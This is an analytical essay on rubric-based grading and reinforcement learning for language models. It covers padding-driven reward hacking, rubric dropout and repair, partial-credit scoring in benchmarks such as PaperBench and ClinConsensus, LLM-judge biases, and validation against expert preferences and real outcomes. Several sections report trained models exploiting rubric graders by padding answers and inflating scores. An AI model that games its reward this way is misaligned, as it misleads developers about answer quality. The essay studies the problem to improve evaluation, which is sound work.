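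The change from adding to grouping also altered more than how the criteria were combined. A grader who gives one overall mark can mark an answer down for burying the referral, even if no criterion mentions this. Sadler made the same point about human assessors. The overall mark may have done as well as the full method partly because it let the grader fill gaps in the rubric. A grader who gives one verdict per group can also do this to some extent. A cleaner test would collect a separate verdict on every criterion and have a program combine them, once by adding and once by grouping.

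Grader error is a third possible cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used Doubao-mini as the grader in all the training runs that rewarded rubric scores. On 28% of the physicians' criteria, a model related to Doubao-mini passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. That share rose to about 45% after the answering model was trained on the sum. In the Scale AI experiments, a stronger grader cut the medical model's loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the 7-point scale. A stronger grader might also have reduced the fall in appropriateness.

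It seems most likely that padding increases the reward when the sum credits every extra item and no criterion penalizes the excess. Correcting either problem helps. However, a plain sum doesn't always make answers worse. On four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't explain the improvement in writing, where the reward also favored unrequested material.

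In all these results, language models judged which answers were better. In the medical study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65), although it was weaker on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). In both studies, people checked only verdicts on single criteria, so no human confirmed the main finding that whole answers got worse. This matters because the judges can disagree. When two of them compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. In medicine both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of decided pairs, so the medical result is much more reliable than the science result.

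The trained models are also small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A larger model may be better at including a requested point without padding, or at finding what the grader will accept.

### Dropping criteria at random

A model can exploit a criterion more easily if the reward includes it at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step. Within a step, all answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The grader still judges the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra grader calls.

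Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change the direction of training on average, but it adds noise, mostly for answers that lead their group because of a single criterion. Suppose one answer is 10 points ahead of its group on one criterion, and another is 2 points ahead on each of five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both answers lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always 0 or 10, while the second's is 4 or 6 in most steps. This should slow the learning of shortcuts that satisfy one criterion, but it should equally slow the learning of a single heavily weighted requirement, such as sending a feverish baby for urgent care.

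Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. In ordinary medical training with an 8-billion-parameter model, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers rose to 72%. In science, every answer from late in training ran to the maximum length. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on separate test questions, as graded by Claude.

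| Field and training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline after the peak but didn't prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given higher scores than continuing with dropout, by 1 point in medicine and 10 in science. This comparison slightly favors early stopping because the best point was picked afterwards. Early stopping also requires regular checks by a grader whose scores aren't used in training. A developer who can run those checks should probably try early stopping first. The results come from one run per setting, and dropping half the medical criteria brought no gain in the smallest model.

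Random removal works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved on random removal in both fields and at every model size. A published method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0, below that of ordinary training. Those criteria may be the ones the model is learning to exploit.

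### Revising the criteria

Dropout doesn't change the rubric's content, so it can't supply a missing criterion. Developers could instead revise the criteria during training. If answers start to fill up with disclaimers after a few hundred steps, a person or a model could compare them with earlier answers and add a criterion against disclaimers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points to work on rubrics that are updated this way, since a rubric written in advance can miss faults that appear only as the model changes. The paper lists such updates as a next step but doesn't test them. Developers would also need a fixed test outside the training to see whether the answers were improving.

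A rubric can also be repaired before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by attacking the rubric, much as Qin and colleagues did to test rubrics. A language model writes a bad answer that gets full marks. If a separate model call confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another call revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the changes. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

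In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, and the repaired one also checks the continent. The average number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests), so the repairs mostly made existing criteria more precise.

The repaired rubrics chose the preferred answer in 77.1% of comparisons, against 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. The same model carries out every step (attack, confirmation, repair and review), so none of them is likely to catch a false claim that the model treats as true.

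The researchers then used the rubrics to train three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 general chat prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. They led in every comparison that adjusted for length or style, which suggests that the gains didn't come from padding. The reward was still an equally weighted sum, so better criteria can help even when nothing else changes. But the researchers didn't track false credits or the accuracy of claims during training, and they call their evidence on reward hacking indirect.

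## Reported scores: what a share of the points says about competence

A benchmark's headline result is usually the average percentage of points that a system earned across all the tasks. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks worth 10 points each, with 4 points for the decisive step, such as the recommendation in a memo, and 6 for smaller steps. Three very different systems could each score 60%.

| Invented system | Its ten answers | Average | Answers with full marks | Answers with the decisive step |
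|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | All have the decisive step and two smaller points | 60% | 0 | 10 |
| Hit or miss | Six are perfect and four are blank | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| Off target | All have the six smaller points only | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The hit-or-miss system may be the most useful to someone who can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, and the off-target system may be of no use to anyone. A reader can't tell from the average which of the three systems they are getting.

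### How credit moves up a PaperBench tree

Long tasks make the problem worse, because they offer many points for work that leads up to the result. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference without using the original code. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications but not the rubric. It writes the code and a script that runs the experiments. The evaluators run the script on a fresh machine, and a language model grades the output.

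Two research engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's authors, over several weeks. The rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement to reproduce the paper, which splits into narrower and narrower requirements until an expert could check one in under 15 minutes. These last requirements, the leaves, are yes-or-no criteria. Every requirement has a weight relative to the others under the same parent, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

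$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c s_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Take an invented branch about an experiment that compares a new method with an old one.

| Requirement under the branch | Weight | Leaves met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the comparison is correct | 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| The comparison runs on both datasets | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| The results show the new method ahead | 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 |

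The branch scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0)/5, or 0.40. If the branch carries half the top-level weight, it adds 20 percentage points to the total, even though the agent never reproduced the finding.

Starace and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improve, though they note that a rubric could consist only of leaves about results. Of the 8,316 leaves, 3,674 (44%) check code, 4,076 (49%) check that something ran, and 566 (7%) check results. These percentages are shares of the leaf count, not of the weight, and the tree structure can keep the more numerous types of leaf from dominating the score. In the largest rubric, only 22 of 1,963 leaves check results. If all the leaves counted equally, those 22 would be worth 1.1% of the score.

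A reduced version of the benchmark grades only the code leaves and never runs the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full version with the same agent software. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports an average of 60.34% on the reduced version, based on five of the papers and the best of three attempts at each. That average is the share of points a language model awarded based only on reading the code.

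### The 2025 scores and where replication stands now

In the main 2025 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0%, o1 13.2%, and the other four models less than 10%. Many runs ended early because the model output a message that it was finished or stuck. When Starace and colleagues changed the agent software so that models couldn't stop early, and prompted them to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%. The rubrics and papers were the same, so these scores measure a model together with its agent software.

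For a human comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. On three of the papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, which they could spread over four weeks, compared with 26.6% for o1. Taking the best of three attempts favours the people, who could also use AI assistants. Even with these advantages, the specialists earned less than half the points, so school grades are the wrong standard for judging a score of 60% on such a rubric.

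*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review, found no later results for this comparison. Newer benchmarks give a better idea of the current state. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, and counts only evidence that appears when evaluators rerun the agent's work from scratch. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can obtain one published number from each of 100 machine-learning papers. *PRBench: End-to-end Paper Reproduction in Physics Research* (2026) has 30 tasks and is unrelated to the law and finance benchmark of the same name.

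| Benchmark | Best result with partial credit | Best rate of full success |
|---|---|---|
| *PAPERBENCHX* | Average score of 59% | 14% of tasks (more than 90% of the points) |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, papers that require training a model | Partial result or better on 70% of papers | 27% of papers |
| Physics PRBench | Overall score of 34% | 0% of tasks |

If one system holds both records in the first row, it averaged between 52% and 54% on its other 80 tasks. Its 59% would then come mostly from unfinished work rather than a mix of perfect and useless attempts. On 71 of the 93 tasks, none of the ten systems scored above 90%.

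Partial credit can also exaggerate the differences between systems. The four agents in RECLAIM reached at least a partial result on 9 to 23 of the 33 papers that required training, but fully reproduced only 5 to 9. None of these agents ran on the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the figures are not an upper limit.

The choice of papers also affects scores. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that every agent did worse on more recently published papers. An average score can therefore fall simply because the builders replaced older papers with newer ones.

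### Alternatives to the average

The strictest alternative is the share of tasks on which a system meets every criterion. A task counted this way has no missing steps, but the standard is very hard to meet when rubrics are long. The median task in PaperBenchX has 38 criteria. A system that met each of them 98% of the time, independently, would complete only 46% of such tasks. A system that made no mistakes would get the same score if the grader got 2% of verdicts wrong. A cut-off of 90% of the points avoids this problem but lets an answer pass without the decisive step if that step is worth less than a tenth of the total.

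Experts can also set a pass mark. In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a barely competent practitioner and estimates the chance that this person would meet each criterion. The pass mark is the sum of each expert's estimates, averaged over the experts. If they estimate a chance of 0.9 for 12 criteria and 0.4 for the other 18, the pass mark is 12 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.4, or 18 out of 30. In another method, experts sort whole answers without seeing the scores, and the typical score of the answers they call borderline becomes the pass mark.

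Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, combine a threshold with partial credit. Each case has 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. An answer that meets $s$ of them receives

$$c = \frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21}$$

so 9 criteria earn nothing, 10 earn 4.8%, 15 earn 28.6% and 30 earn 100%.

Here are all of these measures for two invented systems on five tasks, each with 30 criteria. System A meets 20, 19, 18, 18 and 15 criteria on the five tasks, and System B meets 30, 30, 13, 7 and 4.

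| Measure | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the points | 60% | 56% | A |
| Tasks with every criterion met | 0% | 40% | B |
| Tasks at or above a pass mark of 18 | 80% | 40% | A |
| Tasks at or above a pass mark of 24 | 0% | 40% | B |
| No credit below 10 criteria | 42.9% | 43.8% | B |

Which system is better depends on the work. A is preferable when meeting 18 criteria is enough and a very bad answer would be harmful, and B when only complete work has any value. The pass mark determines which system ranks higher here, so whoever sets it should do so before seeing the results.

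Pass/fail measures also need more tasks to give a precise estimate. The 13 successes out of 93 in PaperBenchX are compatible with a true success rate of about 8% to 22%, if the tasks are a random sample of similar work.

### What the threshold changed in ClinConsensus

Zheng and colleagues based the threshold of 10 on physicians' performance. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded their answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, but the median was 9, so at least half of them would earn nothing under the rule. The threshold is therefore roughly the number of criteria a typical physician's answer meets, which may be many more than a patient needs to be safe. Zheng and colleagues say it isn't a pass mark for clinical use.

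The models also faced a stricter grader than the physicians did. GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers, while physicians graded the physicians' answers. When both judged the same set of model answers, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

The eleven models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under the rule. Most of this gap comes from how the rule calculates credit, though Zheng and colleagues attribute it to answers that pick up scattered points without reaching the threshold. GPT-5.2 met an average of 52.1% of the criteria, or 15.6 out of 30. An answer that met exactly that many would be far above the threshold but get only 31.6% credit, close to the model's actual 32.9%. The model's score would have fallen about as much if every answer had cleared the threshold.

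The rule also ranked all eleven models in the same order as the plain average did, presumably because none was as uneven as System B. Here the threshold was more useful for finding bad answers than for comparing models. In 160 cases, no model met 10 criteria. One of these cases involved a patient on immunotherapy with suspected lung inflammation, and every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps. The models' average score on that case, 27.6%, doesn't show that they shared these omissions.

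The averages are low partly because Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which three earlier models had scored above 50%. If they had kept the easy cases, the same models would have scored higher without being any better at medicine.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Test theory deals with this by estimating ability and difficulty separately. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, proposed a model for tasks that award marks in steps. Each person has an ability $\theta$, and each step from a score of $x-1$ to a score of $x$ has a difficulty $\delta_x$ on the same scale:

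$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{P(x-1)} = \theta - \delta_x$$

When a person's ability equals a step's difficulty, the scores just below and just above that step are equally likely. Someone with more ability is more likely to get the higher score than the lower one.

Suppose a replication task gives one mark if the code is correct, a second if it runs and a third if the results match. The three steps have difficulties of −1, 0.5 and 3.

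| Ability | Average share of the marks | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 2% |
| 1 | 55% | 7% |
| 2 | 69% | 23% |
| 3 | 81% | 48% |

Ability increases by one unit with each row, but the average rises by 17 points, then 14, then 12, while the chance of full marks rises by 5 points, then 16, then 25. A given gain in percentage points therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability, and a system that improves steadily can seem to slow down on one measure while speeding up on the other.

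If every step were one unit harder, a system with an ability of 2 would average 55% instead of 69%. We can't tell from raw percentages on two benchmarks whether the systems differ or only the tasks do. With enough shared tasks or shared systems, the model can put both sets of results on one scale.

The partial credit model wouldn't settle the dispute between Systems A and B. When everyone attempts the same tasks, it ranks people in the same order as their unweighted totals, so A would still lead. It also assumes that one ability explains all the scores, which B's results make doubtful. Estimating the difficulties well takes many test-takers, and PaperBenchX had ten, compared with the thousands who sit a school examination. The scale has no natural pass mark, so experts would still have to decide how much ability the job requires.

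### Which criteria count

The percentage depends on which criteria go into it, even when the answers, tasks and grader stay the same. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put health questions from HealthBench to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. Each percentage is for one kind of criterion and covers only the overviews whose rubrics included that kind.

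| Criteria counted | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| All | 38.2% |
| Accuracy | 54.2% |
| Completeness | 21.6% |
| Communication quality | 64.7% |
| Consensus criteria, shared across many questions | 84.2% |

A press release could accurately report that the overviews earned 84% of the points on criteria that physicians agree on, and a critic could accurately cite 22% from the same study.

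Labels such as "accuracy" can also mislead. The overviews scored 54.2% for accuracy, but 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for errors, so the score does not mean that nearly half of what they said was wrong. For a reader worried about harm, a more direct measure is that 22.2% of the 2,065 overviews whose rubrics named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid made such a claim.

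The mix of criteria can create a pattern across questions. The overviews scored 26.7% on accuracy and completeness together for low-risk questions and 52.4% for high-risk ones. Many high-risk questions were about emergencies, where the overviews nearly always told people to get care. Without the referral criteria, the high-risk score fell to 35.9%, below the 41.3% for medium-risk questions.

### Adjusting for length

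The overviews averaged 283 words, and longer ones tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation of 0.14). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the overviews may have lost points by being short, because the physicians wrote the criteria with longer answers in mind. They report the correlation but don't adjust the scores for length.

An adjustment estimates what each system would have scored at a common length $L_0$:

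$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - b\,(L - L_0)$$

Here $L$ is the system's average response length and $b$ is the gain in score per extra word. Suppose $b$ is 1.5 percentage points per 100 words. One system scores 40% with an average of 300 words, and another scores 45% with 700. Adjusted to 500 words, their scores are 43% and 42%, so the system with shorter responses ranks higher.

The result depends on $b$, which is hard to estimate. Comparing different systems is unreliable because a better system may write more simply because it has more to say. Comparing answers across questions is also unreliable, since hard questions may lead to answers that are both longer and worse. In ClinConsensus, the correlation between length and score was 0.06 over all answers, but 0.21 once Zheng and colleagues controlled for the model and the case. Both correlations are small, but the first alone would make length seem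 almost irrelevant.

Adjusting for length also treats all extra words alike. If the wordier system used its additional 400 words to warn about a drug interaction, the formula subtracts credit it earned. The formula probably subtracts too little for repetition, which adds nothing to the score but still wastes the reader's time. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same word limit in advance, so that each has to choose what to leave out.

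## Comparisons with independent expert judgment and real outcomes

A shared word limit makes two percentages easier to compare, but showing that the higher-scoring answer is more useful takes evidence from outside the rubric. Researchers who say they validated a score against experts may mean any of three checks.

Suppose a tenant asks a law firm how to end an office lease early. The lease allows this on six months' notice, and Friday is the last day to give it. The rubric gives equal weight to five criteria: the memo cites the clause, states the notice period, states the deadline, lists the sums due and describes the repairs required. One memo covers all five in 14 pages, with the deadline on page 11. Another is one page long, covers only the clause, the notice period and the deadline, and comes with a notice ready to sign. The results in the table are invented.

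| Check | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on criteria | Two graders apply the rubric to both memos | They agree on all ten verdicts: 5 of 5 for the long memo, 3 of 5 for the short one |
| Blind preference | Five lawyers who never saw the rubric pick the memo they would send | Four pick the short one |
| Results in use | Similar tenants each receive one of the memos | More tenants with the short memo give notice in time |

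The graders agree perfectly, but the rubric ranks the memos in the wrong order. Expert preference can also mislead. If the lawyers had chosen the long memo for its thoroughness, their choice would have matched the rubric's ranking, but more tenants would still have missed the deadline with that memo than with the other one.

### What agreement on criteria establishes

An automated grader that agrees with experts as closely as they agree with one another can replace them in applying the same rubric, at least to answers like those it was tested on. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, the automated grader gave the same verdict as experts 96.2% of the time (kappa 0.911). The experts could see the task's source material and the grader couldn't, so the rubrics must contain nearly everything a grader needs.

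The experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time because the criteria cover items such as computed values, required fields and formatting rules. Rubric builders can raise agreement by dropping the criteria that require judgment, but the total score may then reflect the quality of the work less accurately.

Agreement among automated graders is weaker evidence than agreement with independent experts, because automated graders tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a much cheaper classifier that returns only probabilities. On all seven sets of work with graded levels, the automated graders agreed more closely with one another than with the human labels. For learners' essays, the average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.38 between graders and 0.18 between graders and labels. Where Jev was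 most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, while independent errors would have produced about 50%. The human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria didn't state, which would explain part of the gap, but a majority vote among such graders would still add little.

A grader can also give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models that judge which of two answers is better. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but favoured answers because of their position. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge without this bias would choose each position half the time. Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time.

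Norman and colleagues also warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a set of human votes on chatbot replies, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance correction can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The two figures probably cover different cases, since the percentage leaves out replies that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them.

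Judges that ignore harmless changes may also ignore important ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both responses in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Judges that rarely changed their verdict after a harmless edit (averaging 0.945, where 1 is ideal) averaged only 0.319 for changing it after a small but relevant edit. Two such judges could agree closely while both missing a sentence that makes a memo unusable.

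### Rubric totals and lawyers' preferences

Checklist scores and global ratings in medical examinations usually came from the same examiner, so comparing them is not a blind test. The reversed preferences in the training experiments came from language models. Asking experts which rubric they prefer, as *FinAutoRubric* (2026) did with three financial analysts, tests the criteria but not the scores.

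Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer in *JudgmentBench*, which used 30 tasks with expert-written rubrics from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth. Then 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, evaluated the answers. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs, never both.

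| Measure | Rubric scores | Paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Single judgments that favoured the intended better answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The difference looks larger in the correlations than in the single judgments because the correlations pool the lawyers' answers. Each comparison on a task had about 17 judgments. If these were independent and equally difficult, a majority would choose the intended answer about 93% of the time when single judgments are right 66.9% of the time, and about 64% of the time when they are right 54.2% of the time.

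Much of the rubrics' weakness came from criteria that didn't separate better answers from worse ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers of different quality earned on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Grading noise probably also contributed. Where several lawyers had used a rubric to score the same answer, their reliability was only 0.442, so this result doesn't clearly show that graders can agree on the criteria and still produce a poor total.

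Length is a bigger problem for the result, because the intended better answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored higher than any lawyer's average. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers saw 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the weaker answer rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

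If length helps an answer as much as it hurts its rival, these figures imply that length added 13.3 points to the original preference and everything else added 7. The rubric scores beat chance by 4.2 points, which isn't far below 7, though they may have benefited from length too. A longer legal analysis may also deserve to win because it covers more. The experiment is good evidence that lawyers' preferences and these rubrics rank answers differently, but much weaker evidence that the preferences are right.

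GPT-5.4 also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. But its order had an average rank correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' order, so a language model wouldn't be a safe substitute for the lawyers.

### Studies in which totals did better

In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a study of the search service Yuanbao, people chose the better of two sets of search results for 2,000 queries. A model's scores matched their choices 79.3% of the time with a rubric and 68.7% without one. Removing the criteria for faults lowered agreement by 6.5 percentage points, while weighting all criteria equally lowered it by only 0.3. However, the people judged qualities that the rubrics were also meant to capture, such as usefulness and freshness, and choosing search results is much simpler than writing a legal memo.

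For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics before seeing the automatically generated ones. The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the experts' scores, close to the agreement among the experts. In one case, the experts' scores for the same work ranged from 0% to 100% because they had written different rubrics, so a single expert's score would have been a poor standard for judging the automated score.

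*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 investment-banking tasks with an average of 150 criteria each. Bankers also judged the work as a whole, without using the rubrics, by rating how close each AI-built spreadsheet or presentation was to something they would send to their boss. They rated none as ready to send. Lau and colleagues report that rubric scores agree with these ratings and with bankers' preferences, but warn that work scoring above 95 can still be unfit for a client.

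They then counted "needs light edits" as acceptable and looked for the rubric score that best matched this judgment. The best system, GPT-5.4, reached that score on 16% of tasks but met every critical criterion on only 2%. So about seven in eight of its "acceptable" deliverables failed at least one criterion that bankers had said work must meet to be fit to share with a client. Light edits might fix those faults, or the bankers may have labelled too many criteria critical, or the automated grader, which gets about 12% of verdicts wrong, may have made mistakes. Asking bankers to review just these deliverables again would be an easy way to find out.

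### GDPval's comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports experts' blind preferences as its main result. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public. A professional with experience in the occupation sets each task and supplies a finished piece of work. Other professionals in the same occupation see the request and reference files, then rank the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For each public task, every model produced three deliverables, and three people graded each one.

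Comparing models with a human deliverable gives the results a fixed reference point, which a ranking of AI systems lacks. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 2025 models tested, won or tied against the human deliverable 47.6% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself.

A win rate also treats all losses alike. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% as catastrophic (for example, a wrong diagnosis). In 23% of cases, they thought GPT-5 should have won.

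GDPval tasks also have rubrics, some of which Aich and colleagues damaged on purpose. But Patwardhan and colleagues report experts' preferences, not rubric totals, so their results can't show whether scoring with the rubrics would produce the same winners. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaces the experts with a language model that is given the rubric before it chooses between the deliverables, so the model's choices aren't independent of the rubric. OpenAI could make the missing comparison without recruiting more experts, by using the rubrics to score the deliverables that experts have already ranked.

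### Licensing scores and later complaints

Medicine has the longest record of following people from a test score into practice. The best-known study, by Robyn Tamblyn and others in *JAMA* in 2007, followed 3,424 physicians who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, after 2 to 12 years of practice, 17.1% had at least one complaint that regulators retained after investigation. Physicians who scored two standard deviations lower on patient communication had a 38% higher rate of such complaints.

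Two standard deviations is roughly the distance between a candidate in the bottom sixth and one in the top sixth. A 38% difference across that distance is useful for deciding what an examination should test, but it is far too small to predict which physicians will receive a complaint, since most low scorers never received one.

Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, compared 9,340 American physicians' ratings from their last year of training with patient complaints in their first year of practice. Physicians rated below the graduation target in professionalism and communication were significantly more likely to receive complaints. With so many physicians, even a modest difference can be statistically significant, and one year is a short time to collect complaints.

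Both studies link a score for dealing with patients to an outcome that depends heavily on that skill. They don't show that a total across all criteria would predict complaints just as well, or that any score predicts missed diagnoses.

The AI benchmarks discussed here stop at expert judgment. Patwardhan and colleagues do estimate how much time a professional would save by trying GPT-5 first, reviewing its work and redoing any task on which it falls short. A task takes a professional 404 minutes on average, a review takes 109, and GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons:

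$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

The professional would finish about 1.12 times as fast, though the model alone is 90 times as fast. The first figure is projected from preferences, because nobody observed professionals working this way, and it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

### Why these comparisons can mislead

Licensing studies can follow only the people who passed. Suppose scores correlate at 0.50 with later performance across all candidates, but only the top half may practise. For normally distributed scores, the correlation among those who practise is

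$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation among all candidates and $u$ is the spread of scores among those who passed, as a share of the spread among everyone. Here $u$ is about 0.60, so the correlation falls to 0.33, even though the examination is just as good. The same thing happens when a benchmark compares only the leading AI systems.

Reliability statistics can also misrepresent a grader's accuracy. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, ran simulations in which the grader always got 4.72% of verdicts wrong. One common reliability coefficient still ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on the material being graded. A low coefficient may therefore reflect answers that were too similar rather than a poor grader.

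Disagreement among experts limits how well any score can match their judgments. In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. A good score could exceed 71% by predicting the majority view. If there were no ties and every comparison were equally hard, each expert would side with the majority about 82% of the time, so a score that always predicted the majority view would agree with an expert at that same rate. The maximum would be 71% if all the disagreement came from comparisons on which experts split evenly.

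Asking more experts doesn't remove the biases they share. Nagl cites research in which law examiners gave higher grades to longer answers, legible handwriting and legal jargon. In Chen and colleagues' study, simple models given only the surface form of replies reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

Outcomes are hard to collect and to interpret. Many harmed patients never complain, and some physicians receive complaints because of where they work. *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners* reports that, in several investigations, a small proportion of practitioners accounted for up to half of all claims, so a few people can determine a study's result. Legal outcomes are also hard to interpret because, as Yang and colleagues point out, an excellent brief can lose on bad facts. When AI produces the work, a professional may correct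 the worst errors before anyone acts on it, so the deliverables that would have done the most harm leave no bad outcome to record.

### A study that would settle it for one benchmark

BankerToolBench would be a good candidate for comparing rubric scores with real outcomes, because banks could measure useful outcomes within weeks. Researchers would first freeze the rubrics and the automated grader. For each of the 100 tasks, they would then collect deliverables from junior bankers and from weak, middling and strong AI systems, all in the same template to hide their origin. Including weak work keeps the sample from covering too narrow a range of quality.

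Two bankers would apply the rubric to some of the deliverables to check the grader. Four others, who had never seen the rubrics, would compare four pairs of deliverables per task and choose the one they would rather send from each pair. The test would measure how often the deliverable with the higher rubric total is the one most of the first three of these four bankers prefer, and whether the fourth banker's choice matches that majority more often than the rubric does. With 400 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, or somewhat more because pairs from the same task resemble each other. Some pairs should have a shorter deliverable with the higher score, so that length can't explain the result.

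At GDPval's pace, the 1,600 comparisons would take over 1,600 hours, which is a lot but less than the more than 5,700 hours the bankers spent building the benchmark.

The last part needs real assignments. Bankers would write rubrics for 300 live assignments before the work began, using the benchmark's procedure. The researchers would assign each assignment to a system at random, because otherwise a bank might give its hardest work to the best system. Senior bankers would correct the work as usual, without knowing the scores. The outcomes would be the minutes they spent, whether they sent the result to the client, and the errors an auditor later found, including in work that nobody had corrected. Comparing each system's benchmark score with its record at a bank wouldn't be enough, because there are too few systems. With nine, a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from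 about 0.07 to 0.93.

The three sets of results would call for different repairs. If the graders agreed but the totals didn't match the bankers' preferences, the builders would need to change the criteria, the weights or how they combine them, not the grader. If the totals matched the preferences but high-scoring work took as long to correct as low-scoring work and contained as many errors, the bankers were probably rewarding polish, and the builders should revise the rubrics using the auditor's list of errors.
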